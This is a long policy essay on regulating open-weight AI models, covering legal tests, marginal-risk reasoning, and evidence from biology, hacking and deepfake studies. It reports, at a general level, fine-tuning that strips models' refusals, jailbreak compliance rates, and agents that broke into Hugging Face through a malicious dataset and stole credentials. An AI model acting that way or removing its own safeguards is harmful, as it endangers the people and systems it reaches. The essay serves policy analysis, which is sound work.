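American courts scrutinise limits on speech far more closely, especially rules that make people get official permission to publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then controlled exports of encryption, refused to let him publish either the code or his paper describing it. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that both were speech under the First Amendment and that the restriction was unconstitutional, according to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. An appeal panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory therefore never became binding precedent.

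It probably wouldn't help a developer who publishes weights. The article points out that programmers write source code in a language people can read, but nobody can read a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a government may restrict the transfer of weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code. In 2001, a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did. Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models are models of expression itself, so any restriction should have to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it.

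The argument from function is convincing for a rule aimed at a model's ability to break into networks. It is less convincing for a rule that covers every large model, because the same weights also help people write essays and read foreign newspapers. A restriction tied to a measured dangerous ability would have a better chance in court than one tied to size. Even so, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

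In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and placed the burden of justifying a refusal on the censor.

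Those protections would also limit entrenchment, because a licensing office can shield established companies through delay, without refusing anyone. If Moonshot had needed to wait six months for a licence, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about eight months behind the leading hosted models on its release, instead of two, and many of its potential customers would have signed up with another company.

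### Montana's right to compute

A Montana law sets a demanding test for government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources privately for lawful purposes. Its central section, the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), requires such restrictions to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The governor signed the law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, from the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours such laws, calls it the first in the world. The Montana Legislature's *Legislative findings* (2025) derive the right from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression.

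The phrases about narrow tailoring and a compelling interest come from strict scrutiny, the test American judges apply to limits on fundamental rights. Tennessee's casket law could not have passed that test, and a state ban on running listed models at home would need real evidence to pass it. But an earlier draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) recognised only interests in public health or safety, and legislators dropped that limit. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2025) lists preventing fraud and protecting children from harmful synthetic content among the interests that might now count.

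The law is weaker than it sounds because it does not override federal law and a later legislature could amend it. Because it includes the words "for lawful purposes," a state could also make it a crime to run a certain model and then argue that nobody was running it lawfully. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures.

### Who has to prove what

Judges in all these disputes ask much the same questions: whether the rule's stated aim is real, whether evidence supports the rule, whether it treats similar things alike, and whether a milder rule would achieve the same aim. The disputes differ most in who has to prove the answers, which often decides the case.

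| Test | Who must prove what |
|---|---|
| GATT Article XX (tyres) | The government must show necessity; the complaining country must name milder alternatives |
| SPS Article 5.7 (fruit) | The government must show that it is gathering evidence and reviewing the measure |
| Rational basis (caskets) | The challenger must rule out every conceivable justification |
| Commerce clause (milk) | Once a rule discriminates against outsiders, the state must show that no neutral rule would work |
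| Licensing of speech (films) | The government must justify each refusal, and quickly |
| Montana's act | The government must demonstrate necessity and narrow tailoring |

For AI, the hardest of these questions is which things are alike. Suppose a government bars data centres from hosting a Chinese open-weight model because it is good at hacking, but lets them host an American one with the same score on the same hacking test. An attacker could do as much damage with either. If officials explain that American developers need the revenue, their reason has nothing to do with hacking, just as Brazil's exemption for Mercosur countries had nothing to do with dengue. If they say that the Chinese model may contain a hidden flaw, their reason does concern safety, but that is a different danger and needs its own evidence.

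A hosted model is not quite like an open-weight model of equal ability, because its host can monitor users and cut them off. This justifies different rules only to the extent that monitoring stops attacks. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model and barely checks what they do with it has a weak claim to lighter rules.

Exempting small companies from a safety rule would reduce entrenchment, but it would be arbitrary by the reasoning in the tyre case, because a firm's size is unrelated to how dangerous its model is. A government could avoid this conflict by testing every model above a given level of ability and paying small firms' testing costs.

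### Where the comparison breaks down

These tests constrain governments much less when they invoke national security. Article XXI of GATT allows a country to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods in transit. It examined whether a real emergency existed but left the choice of measures largely to Russia. American judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, although the law singled out the company by name. The Court gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about Chinese data collection.

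Export controls are even harder to scrutinise. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without asking for public comment, as Lawfare explained after the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. The June order hurt a seller of hosted models, but officials could use the same kind of power to shield one. Much of the evidence in such cases is secret, so outsiders could struggle to tell protection from a genuine safety measure.

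The tests also tend to assume that a mistake can be corrected. If the Sixth Circuit had been wrong about leaking caskets, Tennessee could have set a standard for caskets the following year, but nobody can recall published model weights. The tyre ruling partly addresses this problem, because the Appellate Body preferred preventing waste to cleaning it up afterwards and accepted projections of future harm.

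Irreversible harm doesn't always justify waiting. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model would save its users $100 million a month, and there is a 2 per cent chance that releasing it would lead to $20 billion of damage. Six months of testing would cost users $600 million. If the tests were certain to reveal the danger, they would avoid an expected $400 million of damage, so the delay would not be worth it. If the chance were 5 per cent, they would avoid an expected $1 billion, and the delay would be worth it. If attackers could already do the same damage by other means, the delay would cost just as much and prevent almost nothing.

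## What is marginal risk, and against what is it measured?

A restriction can prevent only harm that would not have happened anyway. Researchers call the harm that a release adds its marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model's weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a release would raise the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack next year from 3 to 4 per cent. Expected harm would rise from $300 million to $400 million, so the marginal risk is $100 million. The absolute risk is the full $400 million, and banning the model would leave $300 million of it in place.

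In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there are few records for estimating their probability, but testers can often compare what people achieve with and without a model.

### Six steps, with phishing as the example

Kapoor and colleagues, who listed the five properties of open weights, also proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, based on threat modelling in computer security. Spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to its victim, shows how the method works. The figures in this example are invented.

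1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case, criminals with little technical skill plan the fraud and leave the writing to a model. A foreign intelligence service would need a separate analysis.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open-weight models. The criminals already defraud 500 people a month of $2,000 each, a total of $1 million.
3. Describe the existing defences. The criminals send a million emails a month, and filters stop 95 per cent of them. Of the 50,000 that arrive, one in a hundred succeeds.
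4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. With an open-weight model, the criminals send twice as many emails, and each email that arrives is twice as likely to succeed. The filters work as well as before, because they catch phishing whoever wrote it. The criminals now defraud 2,000 people of $4 million, so the marginal risk is $3 million a month.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. If email companies improve their filters to stop 98 per cent, the number of victims falls to 800 and the loss to $1.6 million. The marginal risk is then $600,000.
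6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This estimate assumes that the criminals could not have got the same emails from a hosted model. It also assumes that writing was what held them back, and not, for example, the difficulty of moving stolen money.

Skipping a step can change the answer a great deal. An analyst who stopped after step 4 would report five times the risk found at step 5. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing. The study described the threat clearly and partly covered existing losses and possible new defences. But it did not examine how well filters already work, whether open-weight models help criminals get past them, or what its own conclusions assumed. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of different misuses and found six incomplete. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it cannot show by itself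 that open weights add to it.

The method also separates threats that people often discuss together. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open-weight image model on photographs of a particular person, people without expertise could then use the result, and many of the models ran on a laptop or phone. For software flaws, one of their stated assumptions was that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026, so the analysis needs to be redone before anyone relies on that judgement.

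Kapoor and colleagues note that the method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A legislator who knows that a release adds $600,000 of fraud a month still has to find out how much it saves its lawful users.

### Why the baseline decides the answer

To do this subtraction, we need to describe the world without the release, which researchers call the baseline. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that is good at writing attack code, and an equally good open-weight model is already available. Suppose also that attackers will do $200 million of damage a year once the new model is out. The table shows the new model's marginal risk against three common baselines, again with invented figures.

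| What attackers have in the baseline | Damage a year in the baseline | Damage a year after the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Web search and hosted models with safeguards | $140 million | $200 million | $60 million |
| All of these and the open-weight models already released | $200 million | $200 million | Zero |

The model is the same in every row, so a critic can call it a serious danger and its developer can call it harmless, each citing a correct calculation. Only the last row shows what would happen if the developer held the model back. In the other two, the new model's risk includes damage that criminals would do with the old one.

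The other baselines are still useful for different decisions. Comparison with web search estimates how much risk AI has added altogether. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach for five criminal scenarios, including phishing and ransomware attacks on small companies. It estimates the risk if attackers gain nothing from AI, and again if all of them use it fully. The difference between the two estimates is useful to a government planning its defences, but no single release is responsible for all of it. The comparison barely works for some dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no baseline without AI for the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

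Hosted models are a suitable baseline for judging a law that would stop every developer from publishing weights above a new level of ability. If no open-weight model has reached that level yet, the realistic alternative to publication is that people use such models through a provider. The marginal risk then depends heavily on how well the provider's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts against assuming that they do. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), researchers undid the safeguards of the hosted model GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on only ten examples of harmful text. If the safeguards in the table were that weak, damage with hosted models would be close to $200 million, and publishing the weights would add little.

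Developers have used different baselines. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models with models that people could already use, both hosted ones and open-weight ones such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. It gives this comparison more weight than earlier OpenAI releases did because the company could do little to intervene after publishing the weights. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

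Hosted providers could benefit if models are measured against inconsistent baselines. Williams and colleagues examined the safety policies of 13 AI organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, allowed for comparison with competitors' models. If a legislator compared hosted models with competitors' models but open-weight models with web search, an open-weight model would seem to add risk while an equally capable hosted model would not. Hosted and open-weight models should face the same baseline, with the difference in safeguards counted separately.

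### Small steps and a large total

The most recent baseline has a serious weakness, because it rises with every release. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 1 per cent and each of ten releases multiplies it by 1.1. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds about 0.24. A regulator who allowed any release that added less than 0.25 points would approve all ten, although together they raise the yearly risk to about 2.6 per cent (1 × 1.1¹⁰).

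Ten releases could happen within about a year. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo all came out between June and early December 2026, and these are only some of the stronger models. They did not necessarily add 10 per cent each, and a release can reduce the total risk if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

If the baseline for marginal risk keeps shifting, total risk could rise without anyone detecting it. Researchers call this the boiling frog problem. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn of it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one.

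A developer could also exploit the moving baseline deliberately. The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* points out that a company can make any increase in risk look acceptable by spreading it over several smaller releases. A regulator who compares each release only with the previous one would miss the total increase.

### A ceiling on the total

The usual remedy is to keep the marginal test and add an absolute risk limit, a ceiling on total risk that applies however small the latest increase is. Other industries have had such limits for decades. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly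 acceptable. European transport rules also include a relative test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. That test by itself cannot let small increases in risk add up, since it allows no increase.

If the ceiling in the example above were 2 per cent, the regulator would stop the eighth release, because it would raise the yearly risk from 1.95 per cent to 2.14 per cent. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the company should then add safety measures, estimate the risk again, and proceed only once it is below the limit. A developer of open-weight models has to do all of this before publication.

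One difficulty with a ceiling is that nobody can measure the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe to within a tenth of a percentage point, whereas aviation engineers can test parts and count failures. AI companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are measured levels of dangerous ability, but these still leave the tolerated risk vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every company below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can check.

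The other difficulty is that a ceiling favors developers who release first. The eighth developer in the example increased the risk by the same proportion as each one before it, but it alone has to stop, because the first seven used up the allowance. They keep their customers. If some of the seven offered hosted models, a ceiling that applied only to open-weight releases would protect them from new rivals even though they had helped to raise the total. A fairer ceiling would count the contribution of hosted models and require their providers to strengthen safeguards when the total gets too high.

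*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a simpler ceiling with no figures, calling it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) combine a ceiling with a test of marginal risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models. The framework compares each release with existing tools and hosted models, and requires the most testing for releases that go beyond the best hosted models and the least for those well below them. It also suspends any release that crosses a red line, such as a dangerous level of biological or hacking ability.

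The red lines are essential to that scheme. If the best hosted models became able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, an open-weight model with the same ability a year later might be rated far below the best and get only light testing without them. A company that publishes weights has an interest in such a sliding scale, so its acceptance of fixed limits deserves some credit.

### When an equal model is already out

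Defenders of open release have a strong reply to the ceiling. If an equally capable model is already in circulation, withholding another does little, however high the total risk. In the example, a government ban on the eighth release would keep the yearly risk at 1.95 per cent. But if the eighth model were only as capable as the seventh, releasing it would also leave the risk at about 1.95 per cent, so the ban would burden lawful users without protecting anyone.

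Williams and colleagues tested a similar argument, which AI companies use to justify weaker safeguards when a competitor's are already weak. They find that, for misuse, the argument holds only if criminals know about the dangerous model that is already out, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Switching may not be easy if the model needs expensive hardware, and Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold because different models have different strengths. The argument does not fit accidents well either. When one model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second with the same fault will harm additional people if it brings in additional users.

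These objections weaken the reply but don't defeat it. For hacking, the people who matter most are also the most likely to know which open-weight models are good, and switching between two hosted copies usually takes little effort. So a model that has been well known for months probably does remove most of the marginal risk of releasing an equal one. The reply is much weaker when the new model is smaller, easier to run or available in another language, even if its test scores are the same.

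Developers also tend to use this reply before the rival model exists, arguing that restraint is pointless because someone else will publish an equal model soon. The marginal risk is then the harm done before that happens. If a model would enable $40 million of damage a month, and a competitor will publish its equal in six months, holding it back prevents $240 million of damage in total. That may still be worth doing, especially if defenders use the six months to fix weaknesses. But anyone who claims that a restriction would prevent the damage permanently has to explain how it would stop the competitor too.

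When several companies argue at once that they add little marginal risk, the argument can excuse all of them. In a comment on *Marginal Risk is BS*, a reader imagines three companies, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that the first such AI is safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4 per cent with two companies and 89.3 per cent with three, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three points to a very high total. Meta's 2025 safety policy had a similar flaw, because it treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. If two companies published equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would count as critical.

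Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. Judges in some countries would still hold all five operators liable. A legislator can apply the same reasoning by judging a rule for its effect on all the developers it would bind. A rule that stopped both companies would prevent the harm, even if stopping only one would not.

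This makes the first release at each new level of ability the most important one. A restriction imposed before that release can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for some time, but later bans on equally capable models achieve little, and the government has to rely on better defences and on limits for the next level.

### The burden of proof

Kapoor and colleagues would place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI releases. They ask policymakers to consider intervening once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risk is significant. By contrast, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness based on demonstrated safety, and warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

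In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommends against restricting them for now. The law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that NTIA counted only the risks specific to open weights, not those of AI in general. The advocacy group Public Knowledge summarised the finding as insufficient evidence to justify restrictions.

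NTIA supported publication "at this time" but wanted to keep further action possible. It asked the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models and evaluate the evidence, and it named restrictions on access among the possible responses. In effect, this put the burden of proof on the government. The recommendation is now more than two years old, and it came long before open-weight models could carry out much of an attack on a simulated company network.

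No comparable American report has replaced it, but the US government decided in the summer of 2026 not to ban open-weight models, which left the presumption in favour of release in place. International experts now ask more of developers. Bengio and colleagues write that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, and run extra tests to allow for tampering by criminals. Their report does not represent the views of the governments that nominated its advisers. Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel has called for shared risk thresholds. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to secure them, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether companies can do the same when deciding on safety measures.

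A duty to run tests is much lighter than a duty to prove that a model adds no risk, which no developer could meet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. If the law required that proof, nobody could publish model weights, and hosted providers would have the market to themselves.

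Suppose an honest assessment finds a 20 per cent chance that a release would cause serious damage. The release goes ahead if the government has to show that such damage is more likely than not, but the government blocks it if the developer has to show with 95 per cent confidence that there will be none. For any estimate between 5 and 50 per cent, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof and what standard they must meet.

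A legislator can choose between these standards by comparing expected damage with benefits, as when deciding whether to delay a release for testing. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to its users. If it could do $2 billion of damage, blocking it makes sense when the chance of that damage is above 50 per cent. If it could do $20 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. So developers should have to prove little if their model could at worst help with spam, and a good deal if it might help someone start an epidemic.

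Only the developer can test a model before its release or let others do so, which is a good reason to make it produce the first evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof. Evidence from hosted providers is also needed, because the marginal risk of open weights compared with hosted access depends on how many attacks the providers' monitoring stops, and outsiders cannot measure that without the providers' records. If a provider asks for limits on open-weight models but refuses to share those records, legislators have to guess the baseline.

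## How much risk have open-weight models been shown to add?

The best evidence that open-weight models add harm concerns fake sexual images. Testers have carefully measured the models' growing hacking ability, but nobody knows how many extra attacks it has caused. For biological weapons, which could kill far more people, experiments so far suggest that the models add a small amount of risk, though most tested models that are now more than a year old.

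### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Developers usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests, but that rate means little once users can retrain the model. OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time. They trained a version that hardly ever refused, then made it better at answering biology questions with the help of a web browser.

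*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares this version with OpenAI's hosted model o3 on four biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on the other three. It was generally slightly stronger than other open-weight models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on another, and clearly ahead of all the other open-weight models on only one. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. OpenAI concluded that the model would add very little risk and released it.

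OpenAI's comparisons could mislead in both directions. It did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it understated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. For hosted models, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse, which the public cannot use, to represent an attacker who gets round every safeguard. Real attackers probably manage that only some of the time, so gpt-oss may have added more to what they can get from public hosted models than the scores suggest.

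### From test scores to the laboratory

Models do very well on written biology questions. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. AISI finds that the best models now beat PhD-level experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Neither result shows whether an untrained person could use a model to make something dangerous. Researchers have tried to find out with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

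The early studies were small. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most, and perhaps only by chance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several others, including a planning exercise with 15 teams that found no significant benefit from AI, and laboratory pilots with eight and ten people. Pilots that small could easily fail to detect a doubling of the success rate.

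*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In that study, 57 novices tackled biology problems on a computer. Those with AI got a little over 17 per cent right, about three and a half times the score of those with only the web, who got about 5 per cent. Reviewers often describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a virology test, the two groups' average scores were 28 and 5 per cent respectively.

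*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the web without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use or how the equipment worked.

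Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

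The trial is only weak evidence that AI gives no help. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the web group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but hardly anybody did, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect, the kind that would matter most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a hypothetical later finding that AI made success five times as likely to a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people.

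In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a re-analysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), based on the participants' notebooks and their chats with the models. They concentrated on choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that needs no manual skill. Sixty people in the AI group ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces, only some of them right. In the laboratory, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used an unsuitable method.

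That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Bad advice as well as clumsiness had therefore held the novices back. Better advice wouldn't necessarily have raised the overall success rate to 41 per cent, since the 29 may also have been the more careful participants. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and the researchers expect that later trials could find a larger effect.

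Question sets are an inexpensive way to compare models, and a model that does badly on them probably can't teach anybody much. A high score shows what a model can do when asked an expert's question, but as Hong and colleagues point out, novices may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and among the people given AI, those who used it most did no better at growing cells than the rest.

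### What the biology trials leave out

Hong and colleagues compared hosted models with the web, so their estimate covers AI as a whole, and open weights may add less risk. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since overtaken them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 as generally capable as GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

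The trials also concentrate on novices. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that Hong's participants lacked, but may gain speed or knowledge of a neighbouring field from AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work on their own, which would let an expert try far more designs. The 2025 trial did not test this. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) says that, in the newest British results, AISI found that models gave better answers to biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

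Results depend on the kind of attacker researchers assume. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a large budget, while Hong's participants were students with a laptop and eight weeks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, including technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise, a developer could test its model with beginners, find little effect, and report that the model is safe in anyone's hands.

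Even the developers of hosted models are unsure how much their models would help well-funded attackers. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight model with the same knowledge of biology might give the same help without supervision. Nobody has yet used AI in a major biological attack, as far as is publicly known. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first large AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether biological, chemical or digital, as still to come. That is mildly reassuring about past models, but such attacks were rare before AI, so a few years without one would be likely even if the danger had doubled.

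### Hacking

Tests of hacking ability cover open-weight models directly. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, but its results varied widely. It completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI, who estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The two best hosted models completed it six and seven times out of ten. The network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody gave it a way in and told it to attack.

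Kimi K3 did much worse on a harder test, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that gave them full control over what the software ran, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

For these tests, the two institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the American hosted models. That is the right way to measure ability, but it overstates what a criminal would get from a hosted model. A criminal chooses between an open-weight model with no effective safeguards and a hosted model with its safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-development tasks CAISI gave it. A weaker open-weight model can therefore be more useful to someone who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards.

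Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far through the network, so its low price would help most with easy attacks on many targets. These are the developers' prices for hosted access, so an attacker using a private machine would face different costs.

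A lag of four to seven months between models isn't enough to predict when attacks will follow. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the time between releases from the time attackers need to switch to a new model, and both from the damage real attacks do. A criminal group might need months to rebuild its methods around a new open-weight model, or it might switch in an afternoon. We can't tell which from the test scores, and defenders take time to respond too.

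Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks, and they draw it from AI companies' own security analyses. Nobody has such records for models run on private machines, so known cases would involve mostly hosted models even if criminals used hosted and local models equally.

The best-documented attack of 2026 involved a hosted provider's models, so a ban on open-weight models would not have prevented it. In July, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, discovered an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company didn't know at first which model was responsible. OpenAI later said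 it was a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released, according to Fortune (2026).

### Fake sexual images

Someone with a plan for a virus still has to make it, and most of Hong's participants failed at that step. A fake sexual image of a classmate takes no laboratory to make and does harm as soon as somebody sends it. This is why Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that open-weight image models add considerable risk has held up better than their judgement on hacking. The harm can continue even if the models don't improve.

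Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for blackmail and for sexual images made without consent as well documented, but they say systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited. A legislator can be confident that the harm is real, but can't say what share of the images comes from local or hosted models, or how many people would have faked the images with ordinary editing software. The line between local and hosted models is also blurred, because a website that fakes nude pictures for a fee may itself run an open-weight model.

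The argument is stronger still for sexual images of children. Making them is a serious crime in many countries, and a hosted service that stores its users' requests can report them to the police. Local models remove that deterrent, which is a reason to expect them to account for a larger share of these images than of other fakes, but this reasoning doesn't measure that share.

Most of the July 2026 argument was about limiting the largest new language models. Such a limit would do almost nothing about the harm with the clearest evidence, which comes from image models. Those models are small, and developers released capable ones years ago.

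### What refusal rates measure

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) notes that the figures apply only to the versions tested, not to every Chinese or open-weight model.

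The figures show that DeepSeek's refusals were weak. How much risk the model added depends on whether its answers were useful and whether criminals could have found them elsewhere. For example, if DeepSeek answers 94 of 100 malicious requests but a web search would have supplied 80 of those answers, it has given criminals at most 14 new ones. Comparing it with an American model that answers eight would suggest it had added 86. CAISI also found DeepSeek less capable than the best American model, which solved over 20 per cent more hacking and software tasks. A model that complies with every request but does the work badly may be less dangerous than a skilled one that usually refuses.

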